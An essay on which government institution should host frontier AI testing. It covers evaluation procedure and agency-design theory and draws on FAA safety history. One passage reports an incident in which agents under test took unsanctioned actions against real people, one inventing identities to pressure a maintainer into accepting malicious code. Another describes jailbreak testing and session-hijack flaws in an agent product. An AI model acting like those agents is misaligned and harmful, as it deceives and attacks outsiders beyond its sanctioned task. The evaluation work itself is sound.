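# Which Institution Should Host Government AI Testing?

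## What does a government AI tester do, and what does its host control?

In government AI testing, public employees examine advanced AI models to find out what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. Testers focus on frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Governments especially want pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it, while there is still time to fix a flaw or warn the people it could hurt.

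Two testing bodies come up throughout this subject. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

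A government that wants such tests needs an institution to employ the testers. This institution, the host, funds the testers, who report to its head and publish under its rules. A government can reconsider the choice of host even after years of testing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new set of classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the key judgement to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and a consulting role to NIST, which already had a testing centre.

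### One test, step by step

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first years, gives the fullest public account of the testing procedure. Before anyone connects to the model, staff write down the method, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and senior researchers and outside advisers review them. AISI likens this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a study's design before seeing the data. Preparing early also saves time, because testers may have very little of it when a company is close to launch.

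The next step is an access agreement, which developers sign voluntarily. In a March 2026 briefing for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) said its memoranda with AI companies include access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the company's terms of service. Testers need the waiver because they try to get models past their safeguards ("jailbreaking"), which the ordinary terms forbid. The centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

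AISI itself also wants a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. It wants regular talks with the developer's own evaluators and guarantees that the developer will not log the testers' queries. Logged queries could end up in the training data for the developer's next model.

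The testers then need somewhere safe to run the model. To prevent leaks, AISI gives every major AI company and every pre-deployment exercise a code name, and limits information to named groups of staff. Models can also cause harm during a test, as AISI learned in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to solve a hacking challenge. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. One agent invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting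 malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI shut the runs down within about an hour and found no real-world harm. But its general security monitoring had detected the traffic only after the fact, and the evaluation had no live monitoring. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. Secure computing for this work therefore requires network controls and monitoring as well as chips, and when it fails, a public institution has to answer for what the models it was testing did to outsiders.

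AISI sorts the test runs themselves into three tiers, and a worrying result in a quick tier triggers a slower one:

- Light tests are automated. Models answer question sets or work through tasks, and software grades them. The runs take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual work over one to two weeks. Staff devise new attacks and try to draw out abilities that a plain prompt would miss.
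- Elevated tests take several weeks. Domain experts probe the model at length, and AISI may run an "uplift" study, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with, say, an internet search.

At their slowest, the first two tiers alone take four weeks. Trump's order offers the government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with its chosen early users, so a full elevated test would fit only if the testers started it immediately.

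The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what a government tester can produce. The model was already in use, so this was not strictly a pre-deployment test, but Moonshot had yet to release the weights, the files that let anyone run it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model and four days before the date set for the weights. On a simulated corporate network whose 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. On 41 tasks built from real browser flaws, it never gained full control of a target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The testers noted that their simulated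 network had no active defenders and that they had used only a small set of benchmarks. These limits make the results much more useful for comparing models than for forecasting damage.

The developer is usually the first to hear about a tester's findings. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf. In certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists such repairs as one of two purposes, the other being to inform governments. In the US, findings go to a task force called TRAINS, which CAISI chairs and which includes the NSA and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and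 War.

Officials can act on the tester's findings, but the tester cannot stop a release. techUK (2024), a British trade association, described AISI's evaluations as early warnings, not labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Trump's order states that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing.

The remaining decision is whether to publish. AISI keeps its methods confidential, so that nobody can game them, and releases selected results. It can publish quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI also publishes pooled results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on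 two years of tests.

The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's running list of its output shows only a handful of public assessments. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Since then, NIST's list has included draft guidance and assessments of Chinese models, but no assessments of American models.

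### What a tester needs, and how much of it the host controls

Seven needs follow from these steps. The host has a hand in all of them and full control of none.

| Need | Why a test requires it | What the host controls | What lies beyond the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Thorough runs take weeks, and the developer sets the launch date | Legal powers, if it has any, and the terms it can sign | The developer's consent; wishes of higher officials |
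| Skilled staff at competitive pay | Weak testers miss what a model can do | Hiring rules and pay scales, within the law | What AI companies pay |
| Computing power | Long runs need isolated, monitored systems | Budget and security design | The total that the legislature grants |
| Security clearances | Tests of weapons and hacking skills draw on secret knowledge | Cleared posts and classified premises | Vetting by other agencies |
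| Trust of developers | Companies hand over unreleased models without safeguards | Confidentiality, and what else the host does to the same companies | The companies' view of their own interest |
| A hearing among decision-makers | The tester itself cannot act on a finding | The number of layers between tester and minister or president | Whether leaders want to know |
| Freedom to report unwelcome results | A finding can embarrass a company or a government | Publication rules and the director's job security | Classification and orders from above |

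The host's influence is clearest in funding. The American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Staffing is harder to judge from outside, but in the March briefing NIST asked its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests it was struggling to get them.

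Access to models can be entirely outside the host's control. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Britain could not have prevented that request by choosing a different host.

Some of the needs also conflict. Developers share more when they expect confidentiality, but confidentiality reduces what the public learns, as do security clearances. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government's founding paper, argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason to have public testers, but it also gives officials a standing reason to withhold results. The tests under Trump's order are an extreme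 case, since even the rules are hidden. When the administration finalised the tests in August 2026, a White House official gave no details of how it would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

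Access to senior officials can also reduce a tester's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that, by November 2026, the American centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers thought this might bring the centre prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, and both groups could easily be right.

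The host's mission influences a tester less visibly than its budget or chain of command does. The March briefing listed five focus areas for the centre. The first was to support the spread of AI through the US economy, the second was to shape conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, and the fourth was secure deployment. A finding that a leading American model is dangerous serves the fourth aim but is awkward for the first two, and staff can see that without being given an order.

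### Testing, setting standards, regulating, promoting and buying

Governments do several things with AI products that resemble testing or are closely related to it. A tester measures what a model does under stated conditions and reports the results. Setting standards means writing down how others should measure or build, as the centre did in its draft guidelines on automated evaluations. A regulator imposes duties on companies and can penalise those that breach them. Promotion means helping an industry grow and sell, and buying means choosing products for the government's own use.

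One institution can do more than one of these. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets binding safety standards, so it both tests and regulates. The American AI centre does not regulate, but it has a role in the other four. It tests models and writes guidance. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing arm, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), an announcement about a ten-member group of government testers, that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

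The distinction matters because each job gives an agency a reason to want different results. A promoter hopes for good news about the industry's products. A buyer cares whether a model suits the office that will use it, which may have little to do with whether the model can help build a weapon. Even testing and standard-setting can conflict. Trump's order has the NSA's director help set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and then decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside party with the right expertise could then catch a mistake.

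### The kinds of host

Six kinds of institution are candidates to employ the testers.

- A standards agency, such as NIST, specialises in measurement and voluntary guidance, and companies have little to fear from it.
- Another department, such as Energy or Homeland Security, brings its own experts and a seat in the cabinet, along with older duties that compete for its attention.
- A security agency, such as the NSA, already has clearances and secret knowledge of threats, and it publishes little.
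- The head of government's office, such as the White House, offers the shortest path to a decision and the least distance from politics.
- An independent agency is a US agency outside the departments whose heads, by statute, the president may remove only for stated causes.
- A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a privately run institution that works for a sponsoring US agency; the Federation of American Scientists favours such centres as outside assessors because they have secure facilities and technical staff and take no money from the developers whose models they would judge.

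## What happens to a task outside an agency's main mission?

Most institutions that could host AI testing are much older than AI testing. Testing would be added to a main mission, the task that the institution was founded to do and that its staff and overseers judge it by. Researchers have several explanations for why such additions often do badly. The explanations matter for the choice of host because they call for different remedies. Testing may need a new institution if the problem is a clash of cultures, but a better way to measure the neglected work may be enough if the problem is that staff are rewarded for other things.

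### Culture

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the best-known explanation in *Bureaucracy* (1989). Wilson argued that a successful agency usually has a culture, meaning that its staff agree on what their central task is and how to do it. Managers can then trust people in distant offices to act sensibly without detailed orders. But staff give less energy and money to tasks outside the culture, and they resist new tasks that seem to conflict with it.

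One of Wilson's examples is the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. Its staff were used to helping people claim money. Then Congress told the agency to evaluate disability claims, so staff had to treat some applicants as adversaries. According to Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), the change nearly tore apart an agency that had worked well.

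An agency can also build a strong culture deliberately. US law tells the Forest Service to protect wildlife, soil and water as well as to produce timber, but its leaders traditionally put timber first. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) describes how the service's training weeded out nonconformists, and how managers moved rangers around so that they would not grow too close to local communities. Rangers across the country then made fairly consistent decisions, but their duties to protect wildlife, soil and water suffered.

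A comparison by the political scientist Sharon Gilad, which Carrigan and Poole summarise, gives better evidence of how much culture matters than a single case can. Bank supervisors in Britain and Israel both had to limit the risks that banks took and protect customers from bad products. Politicians and the press pushed both to do more for customers. The Israeli supervisors resisted because they saw themselves as guardians of the banks' soundness. Britain's Financial Services Authority wanted to be a world leader in regulation of any kind, so it embraced the change and spent heavily on it. It neglected bank risk, which left Britain more exposed than Israel to the financial crisis. A host with a weak sense of mission may therefore welcome AI testers, but drop them just as readily when the pressure changes.

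Leaders can also override an agency's culture, at least for a while. In 1981 President Reagan chose a pro-industry general counsel for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which sues employers for discrimination. The staff's outlook was very different from the new counsel's, but the number of lawsuits fell almost at once. It rose just as abruptly after the counsel left.

### Rewards and measurement

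Economists reach a similar prediction without assuming anything about culture. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Pay then affects both how hard the worker tries and which tasks get attention. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may teach the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina even gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

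In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the employer sees only a noisy signal of the result. Suppose the employer can measure the first task but not the second. The best bonus for the first task then rises and falls with this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₁₂ is how much work on one task makes further work on the other harder, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, and it may fall to zero however well the employer can measure the first task. The bonus should grow if the tasks help each other, which makes C₁₂ negative.

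Agencies respond to rewards of their own, such as larger budgets, wider powers and praise from legislators. Imagine an agency that promotes an industry and also tests its products. It earns 10 for each unit of promotion, p, and 4 for each unit of testing, t. Both tasks use the same people, and the strain on them grows with the total amount of work, so the cost is (p + t)²/2. The agency maximises:

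10p + 4t − (p + t)²/2

One more unit of either task costs about p + t. The agency gains from expanding promotion until total work reaches 10. At that point another unit of testing would cost 10 and earn 4, so the agency chooses p = 10 and t = 0, even if nobody there is lazy, corrupt or hostile to testing.

Raising the reward for testing somewhat would not help. At 9, the agency would still do no testing, and at 11, it would drop promotion instead. It will divide its effort as its overseers ask only if the two rewards are equal. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore suggest that, when tasks compete this closely, overseers who cannot measure one task may do best to stop rewarding the other.

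Suppose the legislature instead creates two agencies, each with its own staff and a cost equal to half the square of its own effort. The promoter maximises 10p − p²/2 and chooses p = 10. The tester maximises 4t − t²/2 and chooses t = 4. Testing rises from 0 to 4 and promotion stays at 10, but total cost rises from 50 to 58 because the testers need their own staff. If the legislature only renamed the testing office and left it to borrow the promoters' staff, the original problem would remain.

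Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. In their model, the workers should not share responsibility for any task. One should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the hardest to measure. This is a formal argument for separating tasks, and it seems to fit promotion and testing, since officials can count exports much more easily than accidents that never happened. However, this part of the model leaves out any benefit of having one worker do related tasks.

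That benefit can reverse the result. Suppose the promoters' contacts help the testers get early access to products, and the testers' knowledge improves the promoters' advice. The joint agency's cost is then (p² + t²)/2 − 0.2pt. It expands promotion until p − 0.2t = 10 and testing until t − 0.2p = 4, which gives p = 11.25 and t = 6.25. Splitting this agency would cut testing from 6.25 to 4.

The examples differ only in the value of c in the joint agency's cost, (p² + t²)/2 + c × pt. It is 1 when the tasks compete for the same staff and −0.2 when they help each other. With rewards of 10 and 4, a joint agency does more testing than a separate one if c is negative and less if c is positive, and it does none once c reaches 0.4. Separation therefore increases testing when the tasks compete for people and attention, and reduces it when they share knowledge.

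Real tasks usually do some of both, which makes c hard to judge. The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates and also supervises banks. After the financial crisis, critics told Congress that setting interest rates had made it neglect supervision. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2012) recounts the reply from its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker. They said that supervising banks gave the Federal Reserve valuable data for setting interest rates and that its expertise made it a better supervisor. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice chairman to lead it. Congress also moved consumer protection into a new bureau, formally inside the Federal Reserve, with its own presidential appointee.

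A host agency could also separate AI testing from its other work. Carrigan and Poole list several ways to do this, including separate managers, offices, professions and computer systems. Staff on each side then have a clearer job but talk to each other less, and sharing knowledge may have been the reason for putting them in one agency.

### Reputation and the tasks most at risk

Officials seldom receive bonuses, so Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole built a theory around careers instead, in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999). Officials want a reputation for ability, which outsiders judge from results. Good results are stronger evidence of ability when an agency has one clear mission than when it has several. With several missions, hard work therefore does less for an official's reputation, and total effort falls. In the worked example, by contrast, the agency's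 promotion work does well and only testing suffers. Carrigan and Poole count the paper among those that favour dividing agencies with competing missions.

*Too Many Things to Do*, by the law professor Biber (2009), applies the economics to US agencies and finds that they are most likely to neglect secondary goals that interfere with the main one and are hard for outsiders to measure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has traditionally spent more time on accidents than on long-term illness because accidents are easier to trace to a workplace. The Food and Drug Administration has built its reputation on reviewing new medicines and has paid less attention to medicines already on sale. Similarly, a body that excels at testing AI models before deployment could still neglect them after release.

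Biber argues that this neglect can occur even if officials share the legislature's aims and no industry has influenced them. Legislators cannot be sure what officials want, so they reward what they can see. An agency could in principle end the neglect of a goal by finding a better way to measure it. But its history and its staff's professional training often prevent this, and some goals may be impossible to measure well.

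AI testing is vulnerable to this problem because a count of completed evaluations is easy to report but does not show whether the tests found the dangers that mattered. If overseers reward the count, they may get many shallow tests.

### Pressure from outside

A host agency also hears more from AI companies than from the people a dangerous model might hurt. A few companies have a great deal at stake in each testing decision, while the people at risk are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware of the danger. Over time, this one-sided pressure can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees more than the public.

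The usual legal protection for an agency is a limit on when its leaders can be dismissed, which makes it independent. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argued that this view of independence is too narrow and identified five other design features that can counter one-sided pressure. The clearest example is funding. Carrigan and Poole, drawing partly on Barkow's work, explain that an industry can lobby legislators to cut a troublesome agency's budget, so an agency with its own income is harder to punish. They found little systematic evidence for the common fear that an agency funded by industry fees may come to depend on the companies it oversees.

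Independence from politicians protects an agency when the industry mainly uses politicians to influence it. But independence can do harm when the industry influences the agency directly, because fewer people are able to intervene.

In *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, Bagley (2010) pointed out that good design does little for an agency that an industry has already captured. Congress would need the information to recognise the problem and the will to act, and structural reforms might take a very long time to pass. This is a reason to settle a testing body's funding and protections before the companies have learned how to influence it.

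### Other agencies as lobbyists

Splitting an agency is slow and expensive. *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) offers an alternative, in which a second agency that cares about the neglected goal can take part in the host's decisions and lobby for that goal.

According to Biber, this might work even if the host can legally ignore the advice, because the second agency's staff have a reason to measure what the host overlooks. Once their figures are on record, legislators can see how the host is performing, which gives the host more reason to improve. In the worked example, this amounts to raising the reward for testing. An increase from 4 to 6 moves testing from zero to about 1.3 if the tasks compete only moderately (c = 0.5), but has no effect if they compete completely.

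The second agency can also have more than an advisory role. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before doing anything that might harm a protected species, and private citizens can sue to enforce this duty. The White House budget office reviews other agencies' draft regulations under the president's authority. Biber expects these arrangements to work better than advice alone, but they require more lawsuits or more of the president's time.

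When NIST consults on the NSA's classified tests, its role resembles that of an agency lobbying another agency. But a lobbying agency is persuasive partly because others can see its evidence, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the NSA has ignored good advice.

### The statistical evidence

Carrigan tested the general claim against data on most of the US government, first in his 2012 thesis and then in a 2017 book, also called *Structured to Fail*. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme. Carrigan used the part of each grade that measured whether a programme had met its goals, on a scale from 0 to 100. He averaged these scores within each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more money. The final data covered 1,062 programmes in 144 agencies. An agency counted as multiple-purpose if it ran at least one regulatory programme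 and at least one of another kind, such as grants or research.

| Kind of agency | Number | Average score for meeting goals | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

After allowing for funding and political leanings, Carrigan found that the multiple-purpose agencies scored 9.5 points lower than the others, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The gap was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department. Confusion among staff about their agency's goals explained only part of the gap.

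Multiple-purpose agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, so these averages do not show agencies neglecting one task for another. The scores look more like the general loss of effort that Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole predicted. But regulation is the main mission of some of these agencies and a sideline for others, so neglect of regulation in some could cancel out neglect of other programmes in the rest.

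Not every combination of tasks went with low scores. Agencies that combined research and development with other work scored about as well as those that did not. This is mildly encouraging for AI testing, which resembles research more than regulation as long as the tester cannot block a release. But the estimate is so imprecise that a score eight points lower would also fit the data.

Carrigan's 2018 article offers a reason for the difference. Agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies, which left staff less sure of the agency's priorities. A host that helps AI companies win customers while searching their products for dangers would be in a similar position. Research on companies also suggests that the mix of tasks matters more than their number. McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue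 Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* reports that pursuing two goals together can help a firm find changes that serve both, and that frequent face-to-face coordination makes it easier to pursue them together.

The budget office's scores have weaknesses. The Bush administration's own officials assigned them, and agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher. A difference in leanings like that between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with an 11-point difference in score, more than the whole gap between multiple-purpose agencies and the rest. Carrigan adjusted for this, but he could not adjust for whether the agencies' goals were worth pursuing. As the Cato Institute's review of the book notes, a heavy-handed regulator that efficiently ruined an industry might score well.

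A more serious difficulty is that multiple-purpose agencies may have harder jobs. Carrigan had no direct measure of how hard each agency's work was, and legislators may well combine tasks when a problem is so complicated that one agency needs several tools to deal with it. He did consider whether the graders had set these agencies harder goals, but thought it unlikely because they graded each programme separately. He also considered whether poor performance leads politicians to reorganise agencies, and concluded that this would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

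Suppose, hypothetically, that a hard job lowers any agency's score by 19 points, whatever its structure. If three quarters of multiple-purpose agencies had hard jobs and a quarter of the others did, the multiple-purpose agencies would score 9.5 points lower on average. That is the gap Carrigan found, but in this example splitting the agencies would not narrow it.

Carrigan concludes, partly from a close study of the US offshore drilling regulator, that one agency can sometimes do better than two when its tasks need a lot of coordination, so he does not recommend splitting every agency that has several tasks. A better way to learn what separation itself does is to follow one task as a government moves it from one agency to another, and to check what else changed at the same time.

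## Did the FAA's duty to promote aviation weaken safety oversight?

The United States has tried two remedies for a regulator that also promotes its industry. In 1974 Congress fully separated accident investigation from the Transportation Department. In 1996 it kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation safety regulator, intact but reworded its mission. Until then the FAA had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote aviation and to regulate its safety, two aims that can conflict.

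### The double duty of 1958

In the 1950s, the Civil Aeronautics Board set economic and safety rules for civil aviation, while an agency in the Commerce Department enforced the safety rules, directed air traffic and gave out airport grants, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*. The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* gave most of the safety work to a new agency, now the FAA, and left the economic regulation of airlines with the board.

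The act directed the agency's head to "encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics". Promotion was also part of the agency's safety work, because the agency had to regulate air commerce "in such manner as to best promote its development and safety". An official who rejected an expensive safety rule could therefore argue that the law required officials to consider the industry's growth.

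The duty to promote aviation could affect which new airlines the FAA approved and how strict inspectors were with them. It could also make officials prefer a private agreement with a manufacturer to a public order. In June 1972, the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew barely managed to land. FAA staff prepared a binding order to fix the door, but the agency's administrator, John Shaffer, agreed with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, that it would ask airlines to make the changes voluntarily. In March 1974, the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

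Safety can help promote aviation, because people who are afraid of flying buy fewer tickets. In the multitask model, this means that work on one task partly helps the other. The two conflict most over dangers that are rare and expensive to remove, because an airline may neglect such dangers for decades without having an accident.

### Investigators who cannot make rules

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to investigate accidents, but housed it in the same department as the FAA, whose mistakes it might have to expose. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the NTSB from the department. Congress reasoned that investigators had to be free to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that only a "totally separate and independent" body could do so properly.

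The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of accidents, issues recommendations and evaluates how well other agencies protect safety, according to its report *Uncontained Engine Failure/Fire, ValuJet Airlines Flight 597* (1996). The FAA must answer a recommendation within 90 days, but it may refuse to adopt it. The board can then record the answer as unacceptable, publicise the issue and, after the next accident, point out that it gave a warning. By its own count, the bodies it advises have adopted more than four-fifths of its recommendations. The board resembles the lobbying agencies that DeShazo and Freeman described, with the advantage that its evidence is public.

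The FAA's refusal to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in some cargo holds had terrible consequences. Many airliners had "class D" holds, which lacked this equipment because the designers expected any fire to run out of oxygen. *Testimony of Jim Hall, Chairman* (Hall, 1997), given by the NTSB's chairman, describes how this design stayed in use despite repeated warnings. In 1980 a fire that probably started in a cargo hold killed all 301 people on a Saudi Arabian Airlines flight. The FAA's own experiments, completed in 1983, showed that hold linings which met the rules might not withstand a realistic fire. In 1986 the FAA required stronger linings and smaller holds but rejected detectors. Two years later, badly packed chemicals started a fire on an American Airlines flight to Nashville, and everyone escaped. The NTSB then asked for detectors and extinguishers in every class D hold.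 In August 1993 the FAA refused, partly because the equipment had failed the cost-benefit test in Executive Order 12291.

The order covered departments across the executive branch, so a regulator in the Transportation Department would have had to apply the same test as the FAA even if it had no duty to promote aviation, although an independent agency would not. The FAA's use of the test therefore may not show that its promotional duty led it to protect airlines from expense.

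Cost-benefit tests are also very sensitive to guesses about rare disasters. Suppose the equipment cost $100,000 per aircraft and the government valued each life saved at $2.5 million. About 2,800 American passenger aircraft had class D holds, so the rule would cost $280 million and would have to save 112 lives to justify that cost. An analyst would reject the rule if they expected no fatal fires, but would probably accept it if they expected two crashes.

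### ValuJet and the change of mission

On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed old oxygen generators from other ValuJet aircraft and packed them without safety caps. The FAA's accident history, *McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32*, says a stock clerk mistakenly thought the generators were empty and labelled the shipment that way. At least one went off in a class D hold, producing both heat and oxygen, so the fire did not burn itself out. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) concluded that the aircraft would probably not have crashed if the FAA had adopted the board's 1988 recommendations.

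The FAA also had doubts about ValuJet itself. In early 1996 a headquarters office recommended that the agency consider recertifying the airline. According to the NTSB's *ValuJet592 Accident Report*, the office's manager remembered handing the written recommendation to the deputy director of flight standards, who testified that he had known nothing about it. The local office in Atlanta heard the main concerns but did not receive the document until after the crash. It had begun its own intensive check in February and made 306 inspections by 1 May, none at SabreTech or the airline's other outside heavy-maintenance shops. The inspector responsible for SabreTech also oversaw 20 other repair stations and ten aircraft operators.

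Most of this suggests an agency with too few people and poor internal communication. The Atlanta manager testified that ValuJet was hard to inspect because it contracted out its maintenance and training all over the country, while a traditional airline did that work close to the FAA's office.

There is some evidence of promotion too, though much of it concerns the department above the FAA. On 23 April, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña boasted that the department had certified 39 new jet airlines since early 1993 and had an office to help applicants through the process, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up*. The FAA's administrator, David Hinson, had run a low-cost airline. He insisted after the crash that ValuJet was safe, according to Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996), but the FAA grounded the airline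 in June. The NTSB blamed the FAA for weak monitoring and for the missing fire equipment, but did not mention the duty to promote in its statement of causes.

Peña then asked Congress to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety". The Los Angeles Times (1996) noted in an editorial that the proposal had been around for years and that Congress had never had the courage to adopt it.

That October, the U.S. Congress struck the word "promoting" from the FAA's list of aims and "its development and" from the clause on regulation, in a section of *104th Congress Public Law 264* titled "Elimination of dual mandate". It added safety and security as "the highest priorities in air commerce". But Congress kept "encouraging" and extended that aim to cover "new aviation technology". It also kept a section under which the administrator "shall encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety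 of air commerce".

One senator told colleagues that the dual mandate "simply isn't acceptable", according to the Congressional Record. But the negotiators who wrote the final text told the U.S. Congress that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions and wanted only to address "any public perceptions" of a conflict.

Other reforms in the same period had more practical effect than the new mission wording. The FAA made airlines audit their maintenance contractors and get its approval before using new ones. Another part of the Transportation Department banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft. The FAA also reversed its position on cargo fires and required detection and suppression systems. These measures could easily explain any improvement after 1996, so it cannot be attributed to the new wording.

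### How Boeing staff came to act for the FAA

The 1958 act also let the FAA delegate work to private individuals. Under delegation, a company's own staff do checks on the agency's behalf. This lets the regulator use far more specialists than it could hire, and they know the product well.

To get an aircraft design certified, a manufacturer lists the safety requirements that apply and proposes how to show that the design meets each one. The FAA decides which requirements to check itself and leaves the rest to authorised engineers paid by the company. These engineers review the company's tests and calculations and sign for the FAA.

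The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually. In 2005 it introduced a system called Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company to select and manage the engineers. Boeing has worked this way since 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, Boeing had about 1,500 people acting for the FAA, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model when it developed the MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

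Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system. It would work only at high speed and move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could act repeatedly on a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. In March 2016, Boeing had also asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed.

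Over the same years, the FAA delegated more of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, going from 28 early in the project to 79 by November 2016. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, although federal guidelines assume a response within four. Boeing did not share this result and had no legal duty to.

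A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. A bad sensor reading had set off MCAS in both cases. The crashes killed 346 people, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*.

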